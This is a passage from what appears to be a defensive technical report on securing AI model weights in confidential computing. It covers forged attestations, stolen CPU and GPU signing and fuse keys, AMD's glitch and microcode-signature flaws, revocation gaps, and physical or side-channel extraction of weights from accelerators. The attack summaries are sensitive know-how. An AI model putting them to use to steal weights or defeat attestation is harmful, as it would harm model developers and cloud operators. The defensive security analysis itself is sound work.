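NVIDIA's part in the problem was smaller, and published descriptions of its newer systems show no change that would solve it. Asad and Grunseid's August 2026 description of Blackwell still pairs a TDX quote with a separate GPU report. NVIDIA's attestation suite has three services, which check reports, supply reference values and confirm whether certificates are still valid. A borrowed report would pass all three because it comes from a real GPU with a valid certificate. The encrypted PCIe link in the trusted I/O design should let a virtual machine and a GPU identify each other directly. That would make borrowing a report harder when the CPU's quote is genuine, but a thief who forges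 the quote can claim to have such a link.

Phala, whose software the researchers attacked, said on the day of disclosure that its cloud customers remained fully protected, but conceded that attestation alone does not prove where a workload runs (Phala, 2025). According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain network that responded publicly either already controlled who could run its machines or began to do so afterwards.

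### Lists of known machines

The simplest defense is for the key server to accept only machines that the developer or its cloud provider has registered. Every affected processor has a unique identifier, and Intel's certificate ties the processor's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) to that identifier. If a thief extracted a PCK from her own server, the key server would reject it because that server is not registered.

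Several schemes let a provider sign such a list.

- AMD already offers cloud companies a replacement attestation key that AMD certifies for that company, so a report shows whose fleet it came from. It works only on AMD processors.
- Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an owner signs a statement that a particular processor belongs to it. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft standard of July 2026, specify the format. It covers only Intel.
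- Sakurai's TEE Anchor does much the same for Intel, AMD and Arm processors with ordinary certificates, and adds about five milliseconds to each check.

These schemes work well against an outsider, but a technician at the cloud company could defeat them if she can open the racks and has, or can borrow, administrator rights on the host. She could fit an interposer to a registered server, extract its PCK and remove the interposer. Her forged quotes would carry the identifier of a machine on the list, so the key server would accept them. Sakurai explicitly excludes this attacker and leaves physical security to the organisation that owns the machines. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* (2026) that a dishonest operator could also remove a registered machine from the building, and it would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory.

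The list still helps once somebody notices a theft, because the developer can remove the affected machine without waiting for Intel. Intel's scheme has an advantage here, because resetting the processor gives it a new identity and invalidates the old endorsement. Regular resets would limit how long a stolen key stayed useful, even if nobody noticed the theft.

A careful key server could also make the technician's forgery riskier. It should check requests against the number of times each registered machine is expected to start, raise an alarm if a request comes from a server that is already running, and refuse requests from outside the data centre's network. She could time her request to a real restart or send it from inside the network, but she would have less room for error.

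### Proof of Cloud

A list of processors shows who owns a machine. Other proposals are meant to show that the machine is in a particular data centre when it attests. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use "Proof of Cloud" for any cryptographic proof that the hardware is in a facility run by a known provider, and count Intel's endorsements as a simple version.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more demanding check. It combines the CPU's quote with a second one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records what software a machine has started, or from a virtual copy of one. The cloud provider certifies the TPM. The verifier checks that both quotes describe the same virtual machine, which stops an attacker from pairing a quote from her own server with a certificate from a real data centre. Rezabek and colleagues built the system on Intel machines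 in Google's cloud. Sakurai objects that a TPM brings its own weaknesses, and cites delays of 300 to 550 milliseconds per quote. That delay hardly matters for a server that needs about a minute to load a model.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon differ in what they certify for confidential virtual machines today. The table follows the Ritual engineer's comparison.

| Host | Does the attestation identify the operator? |
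|---|---|
| Google Cloud, Intel or AMD confidential virtual machines | No; Google was reportedly working on it |
| Google Confidential Space | Yes, through a token that Google signs, but only for packaged programs (containers) |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, through a virtual TPM that Microsoft certifies |
| AWS Nitro | Yes, AWS signs the whole attestation, but its design does not encrypt memory against a physical attacker |
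| OVH, OpenMetal and similar hosts | No |

Google publishes the start-up firmware of its confidential virtual machines, so anyone can run it at home and obtain an Intel quote that looks the same as one from a Google data centre.

A separate group, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members vote on additions. The plan has three levels, but only the lowest was running when the Ritual engineer reviewed it. That level relies on people visiting each machine to confirm its location, which would be slow for a fleet of thousands of processors. The register also had no public interface for queries.

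Proofs of location were not meant to stop the technician, whose machine really is in the data centre and so passes them. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider will not attack its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would exceed any gain. That is plausible for the company, but the same reasoning may not apply to an employee who can sell the weights and has less to lose if the company's reputation suffers.

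The TPM version may still hinder the technician. Its stricter form, for customers who rent a whole physical server, also measures the host's hypervisor at start-up. TEE.fail depends on a modified kernel, so an attack on a running weight server would probably show up in those measurements. The technician could instead extract the PCK while the server was out of service, restart the server with approved software and forge quotes later, but she would then also need matching evidence from the TPM. That requirement probably ties her to a live machine inside the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues did not analyse this attacker because they trust the provider with physical security.

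The remaining defence is the physical security of the building. The Ritual engineer describes Google's data centres as having armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, and argues that an interposer attack is "loud" because somebody has to bring in the equipment, install it and get the data out. That deters most outsiders, but a technician who replaces memory modules has a good reason to be at the rack holding one. Locked cages, cameras and a rule that two people must be present would protect against her better than any certificate, but a remote key server cannot check whether these measures are in place.

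### Better memory encryption

The only defense against the interposer itself is memory encryption whose output changes with every write. If equal data never produced equal ciphertext, an attacker could not match ciphertext against the dictionary, so neither the cloud employee nor a thief with her own server could recover keys this way. To also stop attacks like Battering RAM, the CPU would have to detect altered or outdated data.

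This protection is hard to scale because the CPU must keep a changing value for every block of memory and protect those values too, which takes space and adds memory traffic. Intel's PC version managed this for 512 megabytes, while a server for large models needs hundreds of gigabytes or more. Chuang and colleagues call for further research on combining this protection with large memory, and expect interposer attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

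A new processor would protect weights only if the key server stopped accepting old processors, which would mean replacing servers that still work. The alternative is to keep the weights' key out of DDR5 and release it straight to the accelerator, whose memory is in the same package as its processor. The key would then never pass through the memory modules where the researchers attached their interposer, and an attacker would have to steal the accelerator's own attestation key instead.

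## Vendor signing keys and keys burned into chips

A key server trusts an accelerator's attestation key only because the manufacturer certifies it. NVIDIA issues each GPU a certificate and also signs the firmware the GPU runs. A thief with the right secret key could therefore pass off a counterfeit GPU as genuine, or run her own firmware on a real one.

### NVIDIA's chain of certificates

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into each GPU's fuses, tiny links that can't be changed once written. Only a security processor inside the GPU can read the key. Gu and colleagues traced the H100's chain of trust from that key up to NVIDIA.

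1. When the GPU starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key. Different firmware gives a different attestation key.
2. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. NVIDIA's provisioning authority signs a certificate for the device identity key.
4. Above that are a certificate for the GPU model and NVIDIA's root certificate.

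The checking software uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot substitute another. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.

NVIDIA uses two other kinds of signature. One authorises firmware to run, and the other covers the reference values and has its own certificate chain.

Gu and colleagues describe these links but don't work out the consequences of losing each one. The consequences in the table are inferences from how the chain works.

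| Stolen secret | What the thief could do | GPUs affected |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU's attestation key | Sign false reports as that GPU running that firmware | One, as long as the key server accepts that firmware |
| A GPU's device identity key | Sign false reports as that GPU running any firmware | One, until NVIDIA revokes its certificate |
| Signing key of the provisioning authority or the GPU model | Certify GPUs that do not exist | All those under the certificate, probably a chip model or generation |
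| NVIDIA's root key | Certify GPUs that do not exist | Every GPU whose chain ends at that root |
| Firmware signing key | Run altered firmware on a genuine GPU | Every GPU that accepts the key, perhaps a whole generation |
| Reference-value signing key | Make altered firmware look official | Every GPU whose values it covers, if the thief can get the firmware to run |
| Revocation service's signing key | Keep a revoked certificate in use | None by itself |

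One device identity key could be enough to steal a model, even if the server's CPU is genuine and uncompromised. Suppose a cloud administrator buys a GPU, extracts its identity key and connects a device that imitates the GPU to a real server. The approved program would receive a valid report, agree on session keys with the device and send it the weights, which the device could then store unencrypted. Building a device that NVIDIA's driver accepts as a GPU would take a lot of engineering. This attack is inferred from the design rather than tested.

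As with CPUs, a key server could block this attack by accepting only registered GPUs. The sample results in Intel's documentation for its attestation service include a unique identifier for each GPU (Intel, 2026). The administrator would then have to extract the key from a registered GPU, which is harder to remove and work on than one she owns.

A thief with the firmware signing key could attack many more machines, but altered firmware would not match NVIDIA's reference values. The thief would also need the key that signs those values, or would have to alter the code that measures the firmware.

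### A $42 attack on AMD's secure processor

AMD's server CPUs also have a small security processor that acts as their root of trust. It manages the memory keys of confidential virtual machines and signs their attestations. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren et al., 2021) describes an attack that took control of this processor on Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3, all the generations that then supported confidential virtual machines.

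The researchers used a fault attack, which makes a chip malfunction at a chosen moment. Briefly lowering the supply voltage made the security processor accept their public key in place of AMD's and then run firmware they had signed. The equipment was a $30 microcontroller and a $12 programmer for flash memory. Preparing one Zen 3 machine took under four hours. The microcontroller then retried the attack automatically, about 1,100 times an hour, and succeeded after an average of 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 and 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

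The researchers demonstrated two capabilities that would help a weight thief. They could install firmware that decrypted a virtual machine's memory, but only with access to the server running it. They also extracted the keys that the chips use to sign attestations. An attacker can extract such a key from any CPU of the right type, including one bought for the purpose, and use it to forge attestations that work against remote targets.

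AMD had tried to limit the damage from a stolen key by tying the newer keys to firmware versions. For each firmware component, the chip starts from a secret S₂₅₅ and applies a one-way hash function H repeatedly:

S_v = H^(255−v)(S₂₅₅)

Here v is the firmware's version number, and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies H. Anyone who has the secret for version 10 can compute the one for version 9 by hashing again, but not the one for version 11. A key stolen through a firmware bug should therefore become useless once AMD fixes the bug and verifiers require the new version.

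Buhren and Krachenfels defeated AMD's version-specific keys by labelling their own firmware as version 255, the highest possible. The chip then released secrets from which they calculated valid keys for every version, including versions AMD had not yet written. A key server that required the latest firmware would have accepted their forgeries.

The paper proposed deriving the keys from a hash of the firmware instead of its version number, so that an attacker who ran her own code would get only keys tied to that code. NVIDIA's attestation key works in a similar way. This design would not help against someone who gained access to the device identity key, because that key can certify any attestation key. The paper also mentions an NVIDIA patent for a circuit that detects voltage drops like these, which it calls promising, but warns that the circuit might miss some glitches.

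### Three claims about Intel's fuse keys

In August 2024, Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted two root keys of Intel's SGX from a processor's fuses. One, the Root Provisioning Key, anchors SGX attestation. Intel (2024) replied that the key was still encrypted, and that anyone who broke the encryption could misuse the key only for that one machine. Mithril Security also judged the extracted keys unusable (*Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*), and heise online called an attack unlikely (*Intel encryption technology SGX*).

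The encryption gave Intel about 19 months of protection. In March 2025, researchers from the same company said they had extracted another key, which protects the fuses' contents. On 31 March 2026, Ermolov claimed to have obtained the Global Wrapping Key. According to Intel (2026), this key decrypts the device-specific SGX key. Intel did not dispute Ermolov's claim in its announcement.

The damage is still narrow. The wrapping key affects only Gemini Lake and its refresh, low-cost chips that Intel sold under the Pentium Silver and Celeron names and that nobody uses to serve frontier models. Intel says that TDX is unaffected. The researchers had physical possession of the machines, used flaws that Intel says it has fixed since 2017, and worked on systems whose manufacturers had skipped recommended security steps. But the encrypted key stayed useless to attackers for less than two years, which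 matters to anyone relying on encryption to protect such a key.

### AMD's microcode signatures

The third case required no physical access. Microcode is the low-level code inside a CPU that carries out its instructions, and manufacturers update it to fix flaws. AMD's chips are designed to accept only microcode that AMD has signed. Google researchers found a way to make the chips accept microcode that did not come from AMD, without using AMD's private signing key.

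To check a signature, the chip first reduces the update to a short fingerprint. A secure fingerprint function makes it practically impossible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. AMD used CMAC, which was meant for a different job and is safe only while its key stays secret. Someone who knows the key can adjust a message until its fingerprint matches another's. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), a mailing-list post, quotes Google's explanation that every Zen CPU must hold the same key to do the check. Extracting the key from one chip would therefore compromise all the others that use it.

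From Zen 1 until at least Zen 4, AMD used an example key printed in a document by NIST, the US standards institute. Google's researchers created public keys with the same fingerprint as AMD's and wrote microcode that matched an existing AMD signature.

An attacker needed administrator rights on the host to exploit the flaw in the CPU's signature check. AMD rated the flaw as high severity and said it could remove the protection from a confidential virtual machine. heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability* lists the affected server CPU series, which include the EPYC 9634 in the H100 server that Gu and colleagues tested. On an unpatched server, the flaw could have exposed weights bound for the GPU even though NVIDIA's own chain was intact.

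### NVIDIA's own record

NVIDIA has lost signing keys before. In 2022, hackers broke into the company and leaked two of its code-signing certificates, which other people used to sign malicious Windows software. The certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them. These certificates did not authorise accelerator firmware, so the leak would not have let anyone forge an attestation or load altered firmware onto a GPU.

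The Unmitigated Risk timeline of breaks in hardware security, which runs to the end of March 2026, lists many attacks on Intel and AMD processors and none on an accelerator's root of trust. The GPU attacks that Gu and colleagues cite exploit electromagnetic leaks, caches and weak separation between programs on one GPU rather than the root of trust, and most assume that the attacker already shares the GPU with the victim. The absence of listed attacks is only weak evidence that the accelerators' chains are stronger, because researchers have had less opportunity to study them. They have studied Intel's and AMD's protections for about a decade, while NVIDIA's first protected GPU went on sale in 2023, costs far more than a Celeron and runs mostly closed firmware.

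### The vendor as a decryption point

Every response to a stolen key assumes that NVIDIA is honest and in control of its own systems. As heise online says of CPUs, confidential computing is supposed to leave users with only the manufacturer to trust, because the manufacturer builds in the signature chain. The manufacturer can therefore expose decrypted weights by signing firmware that leaks them, along with reference values that make the firmware look normal.

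A government could order the vendor to do so, a dishonest employee with access to the signing system could do it secretly, or an intruder could plant code in the vendor's build system. The firmware would need to leak only the session keys, which are tiny, because whoever controls the host can record all the encrypted traffic on its way to the GPU and would then be able to decrypt the weights.

The vendor would normally need someone else's help to exploit malicious firmware. Firmware that leaks data to the host is useful only to someone who can read the host's memory, and firmware altered for a single target has to reach the right machine. A government with authority over both the chip vendor and the cloud provider could order both to cooperate. An employee acting alone would probably have to put the flaw in a general release, where many customers and researchers might notice it.

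Such an order makes most sense against a foreign developer. A government can demand weights directly from a company in its own country, without tampering with the chips of every other customer.

Keys could also leak at the factory. If anyone keeps copies of the identity keys that go into the fuses, a thief who stole them could imitate many GPUs at once without opening one. Intel says that it generates the SGX root seal key at random, burns it into the processor and then removes all traces from its systems. A customer had asked how to validate this, and Intel's answer offers no way to do so. Buyers of NVIDIA GPUs likewise have to trust NVIDIA's handling of the identity keys.

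No source here documents an accelerator vendor deliberately leaking a customer's secrets, and getting caught would do enormous damage to the vendor's business. That is a good reason to expect restraint from the vendor, but it does little to deter a government or an intruder.

### How long repairs took

Google reported the microcode flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024. AMD gave its customers a fix on 17 December, on condition that they kept it secret. In late January 2025, the PC maker ASUS accidentally mentioned the fix on a public download page, and Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, complained that the patch was not yet in the standard Linux firmware collection. The flaw was publicly disclosed on 3 February, 131 days after the report, and Google published its full method and tools in March.

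During those months, developers whom AMD had not told about the flaw had no reason to refuse keys to machines with AMD processors. Afterwards, their key servers could require hosts to have the fix, which AMD says a confidential virtual machine can check through attestation.

The repair took much longer. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) came out in April, more than 18 months after Google's report. It lists EPYC processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says a complete fix needs an update to the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) from each computer's manufacturer. A machine without that update cannot verify microcode in the new format. By then, Ubuntu had adapted its newest release and was still working on the older ones.

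Buhren and Krachenfels' attack had no such repair because it exploits permanent code inside the chip, which AMD cannot update. AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement, and they concluded that everyone must consider attestation broken on those three generations. AMD has no way to revoke the oldest kind of key. Unmitigated Risk likewise calls the extraction of Intel's wrapping key unpatchable, because the secrets are in the fuses. A developer's only full remedy in such cases is to stop sending keys to the affected chips, which is cheap for an old Celeron but very expensive for a data centre full of GPUs.

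### Revoking a stolen key

If a thief extracts one GPU's identity key, NVIDIA can revoke that GPU's certificate without affecting the others, but only after someone notices the theft. The device certificates in Intel's sample results expire on December 31, 9999, so a stolen key will not expire on its own. The certificates for the reference values in the same sample expire in 2027.

Revoking a certificate higher in the chain would also disable the genuine GPUs beneath it. If a thief took the provisioning authority's key, NVIDIA would have to issue new certificates to GPUs already in data centres, and operators would have to decide whether to keep their models running in the meantime. The AMD case suggests that replacing the certificates would take months at least, though NVIDIA might be quicker because it would not need a new BIOS from every manufacturer.

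Revocation also fails if the key server uses an outdated revocation list. The TEE.fail researchers built a bot that issued fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key, and Intel responded by updating its revocation lists. Intel pointed out that the checking tool supplied with the bot used a stored copy of the old list and would keep accepting the fakes. A key server that stores these lists to save time has the same weakness.

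Checking with the vendor every time also makes operators depend on the vendor's service being available. Intel's attestation service does not approve a GPU if NVIDIA's service is unavailable. An operator can run the verifier locally, but it still gets reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA. An outage at NVIDIA could therefore stop new servers from obtaining the weights' key, which gives operators a reason to accept outdated responses.

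### Refusing old firmware

A fix protects weights only if an attacker cannot return the machine to the flawed version. The firmware security company Binarly (2025) warned that attackers can use a documented method to roll microcode back to a vulnerable version. Ubuntu notes that this can also happen by accident, when an older operating system tries to load the new microcode and the machine falls back to the version in its outdated BIOS.

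NVIDIA's attestation report identifies the GPU's driver and firmware versions, so a key server can require a minimum version of each. This works against old but genuine firmware. It fails once an attacker has a key that can sign reports for any version, as Buhren and Krachenfels did.

### A second opinion on the firmware

The model's developer can reduce its dependence on NVIDIA by approving firmware itself. In the simplest version, the developer's key server keeps its own list of accepted firmware fingerprints and releases the decryption key only if the firmware matches both that list and NVIDIA's reference values. If NVIDIA were pressured into signing a special build for one customer's servers, that build's fingerprint would not be on the list, and the server would withhold the key. This protection depends on the first code that runs on the chip measuring the firmware accurately.

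In a stronger version, the chip itself would require the developer's signature as well as the vendor's before running any firmware. Caliptra, an open-source root-of-trust design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced in 2022, supports a signature by the chip's owner in addition to the vendor's. But if a cloud company owns the chip, the model's developer still depends on that company's signature.

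Either way, the developer has to know what it is approving. NVIDIA's firmware is mostly closed, so the developer can confirm that the build is the same as last month's but can't easily tell whether it leaks. Approval lists therefore protect best against a sudden, targeted change and poorly against a flaw present in every copy from the start. They also slow urgent security updates, since each one needs approval.

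Publishing the design makes ordinary mistakes easier to find. AMD's example key lasted through several chip generations partly because outsiders had to reverse-engineer the check to find it. A public specification would probably have exposed it much earlier. An open design protects less against a voltage glitch or a stolen signing key, and customers still can't see whether the factory built the chip to that design.

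Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests on Apple's own servers, shows how outside checking could work. As Unmitigated Risk describes it, Apple records every production build in a public log, users' devices won't communicate with a server whose measurements are not in the log, and researchers can examine the software in a virtual test environment. With a similar log for GPU firmware, a vendor under government orders would have to either publish the leaking build, where someone might examine it, or have key servers reject it. The log would not protect against identity keys being copied at the factory.

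## Reading decrypted weights out of the accelerator

The attacks described so far target keys, signatures or software. Suppose instead that a thief has a genuine accelerator on her workbench, attached to a working server, and it has passed every check and loaded the model. The weights are already in the chip in readable form, so she doesn't need to forge anything. The remaining obstacles are the access rules inside the GPU and the physical difficulty of getting into it.

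### Where the weights are readable

The GPU's copy engines decrypt the weights as they arrive over PCIe and write them to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory chips beside the processor in the same package. On an H100, the weights stay there unencrypted until the operator unloads the model or resets the GPU. To compute, the processor copies some of them into caches, small and fast memories on the processor chip, and from there into registers, the slots that feed the arithmetic units. Encrypting the HBM would leave the weights readable only in the caches and registers, but could not make them unreadable everywhere.

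| Place | What is there | What a thief has to get past |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | All the weights assigned to that GPU, for as long as the model is loaded | The GPU's access rules, or the package |
| Caches | Tens of megabytes at a time, constantly replaced | The same, and the processor chip itself |
| Registers | Less still, replaced even faster | The same as for caches |
| Links between GPUs | Mostly intermediate results | Only the circuit board on Hopper; encryption on Blackwell |

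A thief would sensibly start with methods that don't require opening the chip package. Server hardware normally has a debugging port, called JTAG, and a small management computer that lets technicians control the machine remotely. Nertney (2023) explains in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that confidential mode disables JTAG and limits the management computer to basic information about the card's health.

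She could also try a cold boot attack, which means restarting the GPU and reading its memory before anything erases it. Memory chips lose their contents gradually after the power goes off, and more slowly when they are cold. In 2008, researchers at Princeton recovered encryption keys from ordinary computers this way, in some cases by chilling the memory modules and moving them to another machine. Nertney describes a lock that blocks access to the GPU's memory during a reset until the firmware has wiped it. The lock doesn't protect a memory chip removed from the GPU, but HBM does not unplug like a memory module.

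### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

A GPU can protect its memory by blocking outside requests to read it or by encrypting it. Blocking requests is enough against a hostile operating system, but only encryption helps against someone who taps the wires between the processor and the memory. Published papers disagree about which method NVIDIA's GPUs use.

The H100 stores decrypted weights as plaintext in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), protected only by a firewall that blocks access to the compute protected region from outside. NVIDIA considered HBM safe from common tools such as interposers because it is inside the package, and leaving it unencrypted lets the GPU use its memory at full speed.

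The evidence conflicts on whether the B200, the main data-centre GPU of the Blackwell generation, encrypts its HBM. Chrapek and colleagues wrote that the closely related B100 introduces HBM encryption, but they could not test it because no cloud company offered a B100 in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid wrote that confidential mode keeps weights encrypted in GPU memory. However, their list of what the B200 system encrypts includes PCIe copies, the command channel and NVLink traffic, but not HBM, and they did not audit any security property.

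NVIDIA's documents suggest that the B200 does not encrypt its HBM. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes NVLink encryption as new in Blackwell and does not mention HBM encryption. NVIDIA's release notes from the same month state that a different Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory chips, which are outside the processor's package. The entry for the B200 includes no such statement.

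| GPU | Where its memory is | Encrypted in confidential mode? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | In the package | No |
| B200 (Blackwell) | In the package | Probably not; NVIDIA's documents describe no HBM encryption |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition (Blackwell) | On the circuit board | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | In the package | Unclear |

The B200's speed also fits this reading. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not slow the GPU's arithmetic, whereas Chrapek and colleagues identified memory encryption as a major source of overhead on CPUs. This is weak evidence, because fast enough encryption hardware could make the overhead too small to notice.

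For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises to protect "GPU execution, memory, and register states". Either a firewall or encryption would fit that description, so a developer whose security plan depends on encrypted HBM should ask NVIDIA to state clearly in writing whether the HBM is encrypted.

### Opening the package

The HBM in a B200 consists of eight stacks of bonded memory chips. The stacks and the processor sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon that contains the wiring between them. Each stack has 1,024 data lines, less than a tenth of a millimetre apart and buried under the chips they connect. A DDR5 memory module has 64 data lines and sits in a slot, so the TEE.fail researchers could fit a small board underneath it.

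Tapping a few lines would get a thief very little. With 125 gigabytes of weights spread across 8,192 lines, a perfect recording of one line would contain only about 15 megabytes of scattered bits from different weights. The thief could in theory move the probe from line to line, since the GPU rereads the same weights for each new token, but every move could break the device.

The GPU also has to keep running while she works, because cutting the power destroys the session keys and eventually the contents of the memory. A running H100 can draw 700 watts, and its cooler presses against the top of the package, where she would want to get in. She would have to remove material without damaging the connections and keep the chip cool in some other way.

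Gu and colleagues exclude opening the package to probe its internal links or the HBM from their threat model. They describe such attacks as technically challenging because of the dense wiring and protective layers, and likely to damage the silicon permanently. Nertney and Mandakolathur similarly promise protection against "basic physical attacks" but put "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. One of their goals is that interposers on PCIe and DDR memory should not leak data. TEE.fail undermined the DDR part of that goal two months later, because DDR protection depends on the CPU manufacturer.

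Excluding an attack from the threat model only means that NVIDIA does not promise to stop it. In 2010, the engineer Christopher Tarnovsky announced that, after months of work, he had read the protected contents of a widely used security chip by opening it and placing fine probes on its internal wiring. That chip was far smaller and simpler than a GPU, but its makers had designed it to resist such attacks, whereas the H100 and B200 rely mainly on being difficult to open. Chip manufacturers and specialised laboratories routinely open packages to find out why chips failed, so the equipment and skills exist, and an intelligence agency could probably obtain both. It is much less certain that the agency could keep a GPU running while opening and probing it.

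On an eight-GPU Hopper server, the unencrypted NVLink connections across the circuit board are an easier physical target, because the intermediate results they carry depend on the weights. If a layer did nothing except multiply its input x by a matrix W, then

y = Wx

and someone who saw enough different pairs of x and y could solve for W. A matrix with 10,000 columns would need 10,000 independent inputs, which a few long conversations might supply. Real layers are harder to solve because they combine several matrices with nonlinear steps, and each GPU sends only partial sums over the links. Blackwell's NVLink encryption closes this route.

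### What researchers have recovered so far

Researchers have carried out many physical and side-channel attacks on GPUs and neural networks. Most recovered something other than weights, such as a conversation or the layout of the network. Those that recovered weights worked on small networks.

#### Conversations, architectures and flipped bits

Some attacks read data that earlier programs left in memory. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani showed in *CUDA Leaks* (2016) that this was possible on NVIDIA GPUs of the time, which did not always clear their memory between programs. Sorensen and Khlaifi's *LeftoverLocals* (2024) described a related flaw in GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Their program collected about 181 megabytes of leftover data per question while a victim chatted with an open model of seven billion weights on an AMD desktop card. They used the data to reconstruct the model's answers,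 but did not extract its weights. NVIDIA said its GPUs did not have the flaw. Confidential mode wipes the memory before another customer can use the GPU.

Rowhammer attacks read the same rows of a memory chip over and over, which can disturb neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto were the first to do this on an NVIDIA GPU, in *GPUHammer* (2025), producing eight bit flips on an A6000 workstation card. A single well-placed flip in an image classifier's weights cut its accuracy from about 80% to under 1%. An attacker can ruin a model this way without learning anything about its weights.

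Three 2026 papers, *GDDRHammer*, *GeForge* and *GPUBreach*, made Rowhammer more relevant to theft. Their attacks flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which record which program may use which part of memory. An attacker's program can then read and write other programs' memory on the same GPU, which could contain weights.

These attacks do not transfer easily to a locked accelerator. The attacker has to run her own program on the GPU, but confidential mode assigns the whole GPU to one approved virtual machine. The attacked cards also used GDDR6 memory, which sits on the circuit board. Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on an A100, which uses HBM.

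Other researchers have used a chip's electromagnetic emissions to learn about what it is running. In *Graphics Peeping Unit* (2022), Zhan, Zhang and colleagues recorded a GPU's emissions from several metres away and could tell which website a user was visiting. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues used emissions from a Google Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices such as cameras, to recover the type and size of each layer in the networks it ran, but not the weights.

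Cache attacks infer what one program is doing from its effects on memory it shares with another program. Gu and colleagues point out that such attacks would become critical if an attacker got inside the confidential virtual machine, but that attacker would have easier ways to take the weights.

#### Weights of small networks

The most complete recovery of a model came from PCIe traffic, which confidential mode now encrypts. In *Hermes Attack* (2021), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues recorded this traffic on three ordinary NVIDIA graphics cards and reconstructed whole image-recognition networks, including their weights, that were as accurate as the originals. Hu, Liang and colleagues had earlier recovered only the architecture from similar traffic, in *DeepSniffer* (2020). Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe analysers are common in the industry, so encrypting this link blocked a practical attack.

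In *DeepSteal* (2022), Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues used Rowhammer to recover part of the weights of image classifiers from a computer's main memory, then trained substitute models to fill in the rest. Whether a bit flips under Rowhammer depends partly on the bits around it, so an attacker can learn about a neighbour's data by watching which of her own bits flip.

*BarraCUDA* (2025), by Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, is the closest published attack to the case of an accelerator on an attacker's workbench. They held an electromagnetic probe near the chip in NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and cameras, and recorded its emissions while it processed known inputs. By testing which value of each weight best explained the recordings, they recovered weights from a working GPU without reading its memory.

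Encryption does not stop this method, because the arithmetic units have to work on plaintext. But it would be very hard to use on a large model. A data-centre GPU has more than a hundred times as many arithmetic cores as the smallest Jetson, and their signals overlap. The number of weights is a bigger obstacle, since even at 1,000 per second, reading a trillion would take about 32 years. A thief could split the work among many GPUs running the same model, but she would also need an approved program that accepted her inputs.

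*HyperTheft* (2024), by Yuan, Liu and colleagues, attacked neural networks running inside a CPU's trusted execution environment. The host could see only encrypted memory, but the ciphertext changed in patterns that depended on the network's weights. Yuan and colleagues trained a second network to turn those patterns into weights. The recovered weights were approximate, but a network using them behaved like the original and classified most test inputs correctly. The attack used the same weakness in CPU memory encryption as TEE.fail.

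The last column of the table below is inferred from how confidential mode works, because none of these groups tested their attack against it.

| Attack | Target | What it recovered | Against an H100 in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs | A chatbot's answers | Memory wiping blocks it |
| GPUHammer | NVIDIA workstation card | Nothing; it damaged the model | Needs the attacker's own program on the GPU |
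| GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach | NVIDIA cards with GDDR6 | Access to other programs' GPU memory | Needs the attacker's own program on the GPU |
| TPUXtract | Google Edge TPU | Architecture | Emissions remain, but a far larger chip |
| Hermes Attack | NVIDIA desktop cards | All the weights of small image networks | PCIe encryption blocks it |
| DeepSteal | A computer's main memory | Part of the weights of small image networks | Does not reach the GPU's memory |
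| BarraCUDA | NVIDIA Jetson boards | Weights of small image networks | Possible in principle, far slower than needed |
| HyperTheft | Networks in a protected CPU environment | Approximate weights of small networks | No ciphertext in HBM to watch; the CPU's memory may still leak |

Nobody has publicly extracted a large language model's weights from a data-centre accelerator in confidential mode, whether by probing the package or through a side channel. Nobody has published an attempt to probe the HBM of a running H100 or B200 either, so estimates of how hard this would be rest on engineering judgement. A state laboratory that had succeeded would have little reason to publish.

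### One terabyte on eight accelerators

A thief who managed to read one GPU's memory would usually get only part of the model. For example, if a developer splits a one-terabyte model across a server's eight B200s, each holds 125 gigabytes of weights. Asad and Grunseid measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory per B200, which leaves 58 gigabytes on each for working data.

A thief who opens one of the eight GPUs, keeps it running and copies all its memory gets an eighth of the weights. If the developer split the model by layers, she has about a tenth of the layers in full, and perhaps a few more. If the developer split each matrix across all eight GPUs, which is common for speed, she has a strip of every matrix. Neither portion is enough to run the model.

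An eighth of a model is not comparable to the tenth that RAND advised defenders to treat as a model's effective size. RAND chose a tenth to allow for a thief who can compress or trim a whole model, which requires access to all of it. It is unclear how much an eighth would save someone who tried to train the missing parts.

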